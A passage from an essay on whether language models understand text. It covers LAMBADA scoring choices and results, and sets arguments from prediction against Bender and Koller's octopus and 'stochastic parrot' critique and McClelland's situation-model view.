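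This method is not quite equivalent to predicting the whole word, although *Megatron-LM* describes it that way. In the example, the probability of "miscarriage" is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, slightly less than the 0.28 for "baby". A model with the same probabilities, but with "miscarriage" as a single token in its vocabulary, would have predicted "baby" and got no credit, while the model in the example gets credit.

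Such cases are probably rare in LAMBADA, but tokens can affect scores more under other scoring methods. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which introduces a Portuguese language model, includes a similar last-word test with 2,075 Portuguese passages. The researchers had each model write out its answer and compared the last word. Two older models scored seven to eight points above their published results, which the researchers attribute to how those models split text into tokens.

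### Two versions of the text

Two versions of LAMBADA are also in use. The original release is in lower case, with punctuation and contractions split off, so that "I've" becomes "i 've". OpenAI tested its models on a version with capital letters and normal spacing. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports how much the choice of version affects the score of T0, an 11-billion-parameter model further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions.

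| Text | Format | T0's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain continuation | 18.7% |
| Original | Fill-in-the-blank | 27.8% |
| OpenAI's version | Fill-in-the-blank | 40.5% |

Changing the format added nine points to T0's score on the same passages, and changing the text added almost 13, which together more than doubled the score. The text change may have helped partly because capital letters mark names, and nearly half the answers are names. Models also see far more ordinary text during training than lower-case text with stray spaces. Radford and colleagues saw a similar effect on other language-modelling tests, where undoing this kind of formatting improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5. T0 is only one model, and a weak one on this task, so the gains would probably differ for other models.

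Researchers often publish scores without some of these details, which makes the scores hard to reproduce. The user david5819, in *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran the smallest GPT-2 model through widely used testing software. The model scored 32.56% on OpenAI's version of the text, while Radford and colleagues had reported 45.99%. Nobody in the discussion explained the gap. A missing stop-word filter would account for a difference of roughly this size. But a filter that only affected the guesses wouldn't explain why the perplexity was also worse, at 40.1 instead of 35.1.

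The filter may also have affected comparisons between models in 2019. A *Megatron-LM* model with 355 million parameters got 45.18%, ten points less than a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size. *Megatron-LM* doesn't mention a stop-word filter when it describes the scoring. The two models also had different training data, so the filter is only a plausible explanation for the gap.

These scoring choices can't account for the whole rise. GPT-2 got more than half the passages right with no filter, no examples and no restriction to words in the passage, while the language models of 2016 got practically none. The choices do make small differences between papers meaningless unless the conditions match. GPT-2 beat the previous record by four points, for example, but its filter added more than twice that.

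### What architecture and scale contributed

Paperno and colleagues had expected success to depend on a longer-term memory and the ability to retrieve the right information from it. The models that succeeded were transformers, neural networks built around attention, which weighs all the earlier tokens by relevance for each prediction. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens at once, so it had all of an average 75-word LAMBADA passage available when it made its guess.

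The 2016 guess was therefore partly right. Good models needed access to the earlier sentences and a way to find the relevant parts, but not a separate memory that persists over long stretches of text, because the passages are short enough to process all at once. The memory network that Paperno and colleagues tested had such a memory and still scored 0%.

Attention was not enough by itself. The networks of 2017 and 2018 already used it, but they needed the restriction to words in the passage, and *Universal Transformers* reached only 19% without that restriction. The clearest evidence for the effect of scale comes from families of models that differ mainly in size. Radford and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2:

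| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | 35.13 |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 15.60 |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 10.87 |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 8.63 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in size, though by less each time. The *Megatron-LM* models followed the same pattern, scoring 45.18% with 355 million parameters, 61.73% with 2.5 billion and 66.51% with 8.3 billion.

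GPT-3 used almost the same architecture as GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. The training data had changed as well, so size alone may not explain the gain between them. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which included two collections of books, and LAMBADA consists of passages from books. Size also doesn't guarantee a good score. T0 had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 and got 40.5% at best.

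### How researchers use LAMBADA now

PaLM missed about 530 of the 5,153 test passages. Some of those probably have more than one good answer, as the "coffee" passage does, so even a perfect reader would miss a few. A score of around 90% on this many passages has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a one-point difference between two strong models may be due to chance. Changes in the format or the text can easily shift a score by more than that. LAMBADA is therefore of little further use for comparing the strongest models.

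LAMBADA is still useful for small and experimental models, which have plenty of room to improve. The research group Epoch AI describes it as a "widely used signal" of how well models use extended context. *Manacá-1B* (2026) uses a Portuguese translation as one of four tests of models with around a billion parameters. *Voltic* (2026) uses the English test to study recurrent memory, which LSTMs have and standard transformers lack. That use is closer to what Paperno and colleagues intended in 2016.

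*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses LAMBADA to compare training methods. The researchers trained some models on artificial sequences of matching brackets before training them on ordinary text. Models trained only on ordinary text averaged 33.6% on LAMBADA at the stage the researchers compared, and the bracket training added 2.4 points. The researchers tested all the models with the same software and settings, which makes this small gain easier to interpret than a similar gap between scores from different papers. The gain was also several times larger than the typical variation between stages of training.

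## The case that predicting words well enough requires understanding

In the GPT-2 family, larger models predicted text better and also got more LAMBADA passages right. One explanation is that some words can be predicted only by following the story, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction eventually has to follow it too.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He imagined a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page, so the next word is a name. A really good predictor might narrow it down to two or three suspects, as an attentive reader can. Sutskever said that nobody can do this "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel". He called the argument intuitive and warned that understanding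 is a "nebulous concept", while a model's success at guessing the next word is easy to measure.

The argument has five steps:

1. There are words that a reader or a program can predict reliably only by keeping track of who did what, who knows what, and why.
2. Language models reliably predict such words in texts they have not seen before.
3. So language models keep track of these things.
4. Keeping track of these things is what understanding a text amounts to.
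5. So language models understand texts.

Critics who think text alone cannot produce understanding deny that keeping track of a passage amounts to understanding it. Others suspect memorisation and doubt that the texts were new to the models. The argument also fails if there is a simpler way to find the right words.

### Which words need understanding, and how rare they are

*BOW* (2025), which presents a way of training models to reason about possible next words, uses the example of a narrator whose mother gives them some socks and a swimsuit. The narrator later says, "This winter, to stay warm, I put on a pair of _____". Grammar alone makes "of" likely after "a pair", but the researchers say a reader has to know that people who are cold put on warm clothes to predict "socks".

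The mathematician Geordie Williamson gives a much harder example in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). He hides one symbol in a proof from Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. From the surrounding paragraph, a mathematician can tell that the symbol stands for a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which one it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

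His example shows that there is no upper limit to how hard a next word can be to predict. It is less convincing as evidence about any particular model, because a textbook this famous may well be in the training data, so a test would have to use a new proof.

Words like these are also rare, so they barely affect a model's average score. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes how that score improves as a model learns. Random guessing takes eight bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about five bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to three or four. At around two bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Gwern estimates that people score about 0.7, near the bottom of Shannon's range.

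One of the essay's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned how names relate to gender has to choose between "he" and "she" at random, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, for a mistake that any reader would notice. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and which words go together, most of its remaining errors are of this kind, such as describing a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. Gwern therefore argues that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

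No model predicts ideally, though, and by the same numbers a model could get most of these words wrong and still have a very good average. A low perplexity on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A high LAMBADA score is better evidence, because the test counts only words that people couldn't guess from the last sentence.

Gwern had also never found the argument convincing, despite calling it "logically impeccable." Gwern thought training might need more text than exists, or models might go on absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results largely removed these doubts.

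### How text alone could teach meaning

Whether keeping track of a story amounts to understanding it depends partly on what meaning is. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning describes the dominant account, on which a word's meaning is the set of things or situations in the world that it describes. On that account, a system trained only on text seems to lack the meaning.

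Manning proposes instead that a word's meaning comes from its network of connections to objects or other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one understands the word reasonably well, and someone who has also heard one understands it better. A person who has only been told that it is like an Indian oboe still connects the word with India, reeds and music. Even a reader who knows it only from a novel, where shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house because the groom's family will expect them, learns something about its place in weddings that the person who held one may not know.

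So understanding comes in degrees, and Manning thinks there is "no doubt" that language models learn meanings in this sense, though often very incompletely. He explains that prediction is an effective way to train them because grammar, the connotations of words and facts about the world all help with guessing a missing word. A model that practises enough will therefore pick up some of each. In 2022 he expected models to continue to lack a human-level ability for careful logical reasoning, but the Olympiad results of 2025 suggest he was too pessimistic.

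Conceptual role theory, a more developed version of this idea from philosophy, holds that a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply it to language models. They first argue that what a word refers to can't determine its meaning. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live even though the city has no king.

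Their best example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, bigger than a house, or purely electronic, and we would still call it a stamp. All of these share a role, which is roughly that you pay for one so that someone will deliver your letter. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them. The meaning of "stamp" had shifted slightly because the meaning of "payment" had changed.

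Text contains a lot of information about such roles. During training, a network has to make "letter" and "delivered" more probable in passages about stamps, and "bought" more probable than "baked". It uses the same internal numbers for "stamp" in thousands of different passages. It can therefore predict these words most efficiently if those numbers relate stamps to payment, letters and delivery in roughly the way people do. If conceptual role theory is right, a network with these relations already has part of the meaning of "stamp".

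Piantadosi and Hill think models can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. Sutskever makes a similar claim in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, where he calls text "a projection of the world". His example is that models trained only on text know that red is more like orange than like blue. He accepts that some things are much easier to learn by seeing them. But he argues that a model can make up for some of what it hasn't seen because it can train on trillions of words, while a person hears only about a billion in a lifetime.

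The comparison with gravity shows that a learner could recover concepts from text, but not that language models do. Very different causes can produce similar observations, so a network might predict the same words using some other set of relations. Piantadosi and Hill treat this as an empirical question and think the evidence so far gives a "promising, partial affirmative". They also say that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data, architecture or training goal, only from how its internal states relate to each other. That rules out the common argument that models can't understand because they only predict words, but it also means that predicting words well doesn't show that a model understands them.

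Their conclusion is also more modest than the paper's title might suggest. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others, and accept that a system trained only on text lacks some of what people know. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), experts were divided at the time, with about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreeing that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

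### What recent defenders claim

The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, focuses more on use than on understanding. He argues that a general-purpose network can learn language from a lot of text and a simple rule for reducing its prediction errors. Some linguists had objected that ChatGPT failed to draw the correct tree diagram of a complicated sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either and is still a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes, by which he means things like working out what other people think, cooperating with them and persuading them.

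Lupyan also doubts that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all be mistaking parroting for competence. This is weaker evidence, because users can often tell whether an answer helped them but not how the model arrived at it.

ChatGPT also had further training beyond word prediction, and Lupyan thinks this made a large difference. He describes models trained only to predict text as "lousy conversationalists". In preliminary tests, such models could write an implausible sentence like "A cat barks at the dog", but they struggled to write a meaningless one. A small amount of further training seemed to give them this ability, even though the training examples had nothing to do with judging grammar. Word prediction may have already taught the models the difference between nonsense and bad grammar, so that they only had to learn to use it on request. That would support the argument from prediction,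 but the tests don't establish it.

Keller and Eisenmann respond to people who think next-token prediction is too simple a goal to produce anything like thought. They compare training to evolution, crediting the point to Hussain and colleagues. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and this simple pressure has led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. A network trained only to predict tokens might likewise learn to track characters and their motives, because doing so helps it predict.

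This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that any given model has developed such abilities. Bacteria evolved under the same pressure and reproduce extremely well without social bonds. Researchers have to look at how a model works inside to find out which case it resembles.

A related objection is that language models only model their training text, rather like a compressed copy of it. *Modelling Language* (2024), a philosophy paper, replies that a compressed image file is meant to reproduce one particular image, while developers train language models to predict text the models haven't seen. This training favours patterns that also hold in new text, including the conventions of the language.

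Keller and Eisenmann also reject the idea that a system either thinks as people do or doesn't think at all. If that were true, failing a single task that people can do would prove that a model lacks the ability entirely. They point out that such abilities vary among people as well. A single test result, good or bad, therefore can't show whether a model understands language in general.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that understanding mostly doesn't require conscious experience. Some people think it does, in which case no amount of tracking would be enough. Masley compares "understand" to "lift", a word people now use for forklifts although once only people and animals lifted things. He claims that what models do is real thinking and understanding, but not that they are conscious or can do all the thinking people can.

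### Whether there is a cheaper way to the right word

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a program can reliably produce the right word only by keeping track of the story. In the socks example, the passage mentions socks and a swimsuit, and of these only "socks" goes with "a pair of". A program would get the answer right if it picked a recently mentioned noun that often follows that phrase, even if it knew nothing about winter.

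The detective novel is harder, but it has few suspects and follows familiar conventions. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) describes two imaginary detectives, a "gullible" one who may rely on only one prominent clue and a "brilliant" one who makes the best possible use of all the clues. If the prominent clue points to the real culprit, both detectives will name the same person, so a model's correct answer alone won't show which detective it resembles.

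Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, turned Sutskever's example into a test using out-of-copyright mystery stories. GPT-4-turbo named the right culprit 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%, but Gupta acknowledges that the models had probably trained on these stories and on summaries of them. Accuracy dropped when Gupta swapped the characters' names, as one would expect if the models were partly remembering the answers. It was higher again when the characters had the names of film stars or Harry Potter characters, so remembered names can't be the whole explanation. Gupta also doesn't mention removing the scene that reveals the culprit, so the models could still have copied the name from the detective's accusation.

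Defenders can reply that no single shortcut works for long. Gwern accepts that neural networks are "lazy" and learn superficial patterns first, but argues that these patterns stop being the easiest solution once the training text is large and varied enough. For example, a network could memorise the answers to a few thousand additions. But it would need a million answers to cover every pair of numbers below a thousand, and a trillion for numbers below a million, so at some point it is easier to learn how to add.

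This argument is convincing for arithmetic, where the rule is short and always right. Stories have no such rule, only many loose regularities about things like who tends to speak next or what people drink at breakfast. A model that learned enough of these might score very well on LAMBADA without any general ability to follow a plot.

Another possible reply is that people rely on patterns too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares how people and language models reason about cause and effect in everyday situations. The parts of the models that responded to a situation's specific content, rather than its abstract structure, contributed most to making the models' answers resemble people's. The researchers conclude that models generalise in human-like ways because they match patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) similarly argues that the question is what kind of patterns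 a model has learned. A pattern like "people who beg for mercy are afraid of what is coming" already involves some understanding, unlike a pattern such as "the answer is usually a recent name".

A tester can check whether a model follows a story's clues by editing the story and seeing whether the prediction changes with it. Suppose the murderer in a new story must be left-handed, and a sentence in chapter two shows the gardener writing with his left hand. If the tester rewrites that sentence to be about the cook, a model that has followed the clues should now name the cook. If the tester changes the colour of the gardener's hat instead, the model should still name the gardener. Consistent results like these over many unfamiliar stories would strongly support the argument from prediction. The argument would fail for those stories if the model kept naming the gardener regardless of the clues,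 or if a crude guessing rule did just as well.

Asking for more than a name also helps. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) has models pick out the sentences that serve as evidence, so that a lucky guess earns less credit. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, gave models and people cases from a detective board game, revealed the evidence a piece at a time, and asked for answers in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%, though they did worse on the longer cases. It would be hard to get such results just by picking a likely name. However, about half of the improvement came with models built to reason in intermediate steps, which have training beyond word prediction, so the results are better evidence of what current systems can do than of what prediction alone can teach.

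There is also evidence that a model can predict well with a poor grasp of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation, where they knew the exact rules. The models did well on existing tests of whether they had learned those rules, but stricter tests showed that what they had learned was much less coherent than it seemed. Models like these can fail when a task changes only slightly.

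## The case that training on text alone cannot produce understanding

The argument from prediction assumes that text contains enough information for a network to learn what words mean. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument depends largely on how they define "meaning". The paper followed a long argument on Twitter in 2018, and *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, reports that the claim has since caused "sometimes outright confusion".

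### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller use "form" for any part of language that someone can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A speaker produces form for a purpose, such as getting someone to open a window, and they call this purpose the communicative intent. Meaning is the relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Each member of M is a pair (e, i) of an expression and an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

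A listener usually works out what a speaker means in two stages. They first recognize an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it, then combine it with the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means putting a hand inside their coat. In another example, from Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, one person is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. The first person concludes that the other thinks they should take the umbrella, but the other replies that they didn't say that.

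Both stages lead outside language. An intent can be about a window, a bank account or an imaginary country. Even conventional meaning needs something like a way of checking whether a sentence is true. The argument is then short:

1. Meaning connects form to something that isn't form.
2. A language model gets only form in training.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover what it connects to.
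4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The first step is a definition, and people who think a word's meaning is its role among other concepts will reject it. Bender and Koller reply that a definition without this link leaves out a core function of language, conveying intents. The second step was true of the models they discussed but no longer holds for most chatbots. The third step is the hardest to defend, because people often infer things they have never observed by studying the traces those things leave.

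To support this claim, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub. The training data includes the programs but not what they do when they run. A tester then gives the model a program and asks for its output. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need, and they say that this is their point.

They also mention a problem with the example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. I don't think the developers would need to do this, because ordinary training already rewards interpreting the tests. The expected result in a unit test is more text to predict, and a model that can work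 out what the code returns will predict it better.

Ordinary prose has its own version of this, as when a recipe comes with complaints about how the dish turned out.

### The octopus

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. A and B, two English speakers, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict B's replies accurately. It also notices which words appear in similar contexts. But it has never seen the islands, so it couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

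O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B's turned out. O can't connect "rope" or "coconut" to anything, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B did when A wrote similar messages. A may well accept the reply, but only because she assumes that someone on the other island meant something by it.

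Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say that O would be found out at this point, if A survived.

They gave GPT-2 the same problem and printed its first five answers. One was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait for the bear to leave and then "give her all of the sticks". They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but not what the words mean.

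Current chatbots give much better advice than the octopus, partly because they learn from far more text. Two people chatting about their evenings may never mention how to fight a bear, but a language model's training text includes survival guides, reports of attacks and instructions for sharpening wood. From these, a model could learn that a long, sharp stick keeps an animal further away than a short one, without ever seeing a stick. The model still couldn't pick out a stick from a row of objects, but A can't test that by telegraph.

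Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter. People keep thinking of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They overlook the possibility that O learns general relations from the messages and applies them to new ones.

There is some evidence that a network can sometimes recover a hidden situation from the sequence of symbols it produced. Researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and the incoherent models that Vafa and colleagues found suggest that networks can fail to recover the situation even in simple settings. The result also doesn't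 show that the network connects its representation to any actual board, which is the kind of link Bender and Koller require.

### What the octopus implies for LAMBADA

The answer to a LAMBADA passage is a word, which is a piece of linguistic form. The thought experiment assumes that the octopus is excellent at predicting form, so a score of 90% is compatible with it. Bender and Koller even suggest that a learner without meaning could get "high scores in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway". They don't say how high, so the rise in LAMBADA scores neither confirms nor refutes their view.

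The scores do make the view harder to defend. To fill in "miscarriage", a reader has to catch the woman's hint, which looks very much like working out what a speaker intends from her words, although the speakers are fictional. If models find such words using only patterns of form, then those patterns are enough for much of what seemed to need understanding. However, filling in "coffee" correctly doesn't show that a model could recognise a cup of coffee, and no last-word test could show this.

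### The Chinese Room

Bender and Koller's argument resembles one that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with books of rules. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers that look like a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that running a program that gives the right answers isn't enough to make a computer understand it either.

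Searle assumes that the behaviour is perfect and still denies understanding, whereas the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is meant to fail. Bender and Koller leave open whether a machine that passed every conversational test would be intelligent, but they argue that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Test results can therefore count against their argument but not against Searle's.

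Bender and Koller object to a way of learning, so a machine that learned differently might understand, but Searle denies that running any program is enough. When critics suggested giving the computer a camera and a robot body, he answered that the man in the room would just receive more symbols. Other critics said that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing, but this persuades only those who already think the system has no understanding that the man can't report.

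### How much people learn from words

Children don't seem to learn a language just by hearing it. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German. In an experiment, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word for an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either.

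These studies are good evidence about children but weak evidence about machines, which learn very differently and from far more text. They also fit awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Television pairs words with pictures, so if children can't learn language from it, they must be missing something other than a view of the world, and the studies suggest it is interaction with another person.

Adults learn a great deal from words alone, including about things they will never see. In 2021, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared language models to deafblind people, citing Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender objects that Agüera y Arcas can't show that models have inner lives and relationships as people do. She also argues that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. She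 found the same comparison in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026.

Her objection doesn't address how much a person can learn about colour or sound from other people's descriptions. The 2020 paper has a better answer, based on an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A blind person who learns about "red" from conversation already knows many other words through touch, hearing and dealings with people. So the human evidence shows that most words don't need their own connection to experience, but it doesn't show that a learner can start with none.

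### What "stochastic parrot" meant

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper is mainly about other risks of large models, such as their environmental impact and the prejudices in their training data, but it also describes a language model as something that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

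Bender, Gebru and colleagues state that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of it. Their reasons are the argument from form and the finding that models' scores fell when researchers removed accidental clues from the test data. They ask whether a model that can "cheat its way through tests" teaches us anything about building machines that understand.

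"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why a language model's output seems meaningful. People make sense of language by modelling the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when they don't know who wrote the text, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". This is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot, but it would be true whether or not the chatbot understood anything. The paper goes further and claims that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". This claim is about what happens inside a network, and Othello-GPT is evidence that training on sequences can produce such a model, at least for a very small world.

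Bender has kept using the phrase, including in the title of a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which Lupyan quotes, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that language models manipulate form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent".

Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, has qualified it in a 2026 post titled "No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay critical of the phrase, Mitchell says that AI systems as such don't count as stochastic parrots, but defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human. The essay agrees that this danger is real, but argues that the 2021 paper made that point separately and that the phrase wasn't originally meant to express it.

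The essay also argues that people now use the phrase to make different claims. Some mean that language models are simple, some that society needs to hold someone accountable for them, and some that the models have no goals. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that different evidence would change each group's mind, so a result that refutes one claim may not affect the others.

Comparing language models to parrots may also underestimate parrots. In *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, Mawhorter (2026) argues that a parrot that answers "Polly want a cracker?" knows what "cracker" refers to. The bird has eaten crackers, so it has the connection between word and thing that Bender and Koller say a language model lacks.

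### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data also included some connection to the world, and they call this an "exciting avenue of research". Their examples of such data include photos and conversations with signs of whether the listener understood, such as eye movements.

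Many current models have had this kind of training. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photos, with nothing to show which words go with which photos. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Training on pictures with captions provides the missing connection between words and images. Human ratings of a model's answers also provide some information about intent, since they indicate whether an answer gave people what they wanted. And a model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the result gets the information missing from the Java example.

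The 2020 argument therefore doesn't apply to these models. This doesn't mean they understand, because Bender and Koller said only that such data might make learning possible. How much a model can learn from it probably varies by subject. A caption connects "dog" with what dogs look like, but gives little information about what someone wants when they shout "Dog!" from across a field. The connection is much more complete for programming, since running a program shows exactly what it does.

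Bender hasn't softened her view in response. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are still "only manipulating linguistic form". She discusses human ratings as hidden and undervalued labour, not as a source of information about meaning.

Bender's recent case relies more on what communication is. In her 2026 lecture, she describes it as something people do together, each forming an idea of what the other knows and wants. One of her headings is "The meaning is not in the text." If so, adding pictures to the training data won't be enough for understanding, because a chatbot isn't someone who wants to tell the reader anything. This is a stronger claim than the one in 2020, so its defenders also have to explain why a system that keeps track of what a user wants, and acts on it over many steps, still has no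 intents of the relevant kind.

Bender explains why people would believe in such intents even if there were none. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. ELIZA shows that people can be badly wrong about a program's understanding, but its rules were simple enough to read and check. Nobody can read and check a modern network's billions of parameters that way, so the comparison doesn't settle what those networks do.

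### What would count as evidence against it

Bender and Koller made one easily checked prediction, that completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-2's answers included seven, six and ten. The prediction proved wrong the same year, when Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing some examples.

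Bender and Koller also discuss translation systems, built in 2018, that learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They admit that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then say it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could give the same reply about any task a text-only model learns to do, and if they always did, no test score could count against them. Lupyan makes a similar complaint using a short story in which bears discover fire. He writes that one could insist it isn't real fire, or wonder whether we were mistaken about bears.

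Bender thinks scores can't support claims about what a model can do without a theory of how the system produces its answers. She also wants developers to test their systems rigorously, even "severely". Researchers could in principle meet both demands by studying a network's internal workings and giving it problems that its training text doesn't cover.

Researchers could test the octopus argument directly by training a model on text alone, then showing it labelled photos of a few objects and asking it to pick out others that it knows only by name. If it did much better than a similar model without the text training, it must have learned something from text about what words refer to. Developers would have to train a model specially, since most leading models have already been trained on images. That result would count against the 2020 argument, but not against the view that only someone with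 intents of their own can communicate, and it is hard to think of a test result that would.

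## The view that models understand in some ways and not in others

Some researchers think the question of whether language models understand has no single answer, because understanding a text takes several abilities and a model can have some of them without the others. The arguments from prediction and from form, by contrast, both lead to a single answer.

### Language as one part of a larger system

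In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) argue that people use language to understand situations. A situation consists of things or people, how they relate to each other, and how that changes. It can be a cat on a mat, a boy hitting a ball, or a court striking down a law. Understanding a situation means forming a representation of it, which may be incomplete or wrong.

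In one example, the first sentence says that John spreads jam on some bread, and the second says that the knife had poison on it. Readers realise that the bread is now dangerous, although neither sentence says so, and they could have learned the same thing from a silent film. People also tend to remember the situation better than the wording. In work by Bransford and colleagues, people heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under it. They later rejected a version in which the fish swam under "them", because the frogs were beside the log. When the frogs had been on the log, people accepted the version with "them", since a fish that swims under the log also swims under the frogs.

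Another example could almost be a LAMBADA passage. John puts some beer in a cooler and goes to play volleyball, and someone takes the beer out. When John opens the cooler, he finds that the beer is "gone". If the person had taken the ice instead, the beer would be "warm". A model that reliably gets both versions right must have something that works like a record of what is in the cooler. LAMBADA has only one version of each passage, so it can't show whether a model's answer would change with the story.

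McClelland and colleagues thought the text models of 2020 lacked three parts of the human system. The first was input other than text. People look at a full wine glass when they hear "The man will drink" and at an empty beer glass when they hear "The man drank", so they combine words and vision almost immediately.

The second was action. In one experiment, a neural network controlled a simulated body in a virtual room. It learned to lift 20 objects but practised putting only ten of them in a particular place. It could then put the other ten there on command more than 90% of the time. Networks that saw only still images, or a flat grid from a fixed viewpoint, generalised much less well.

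The third was lasting memory. GPT-3 could use a new word correctly after seeing it once, but it lost the word as soon as the text left its context. McClelland and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a patient without the medial temporal lobes, the part of the brain that stores new experiences.

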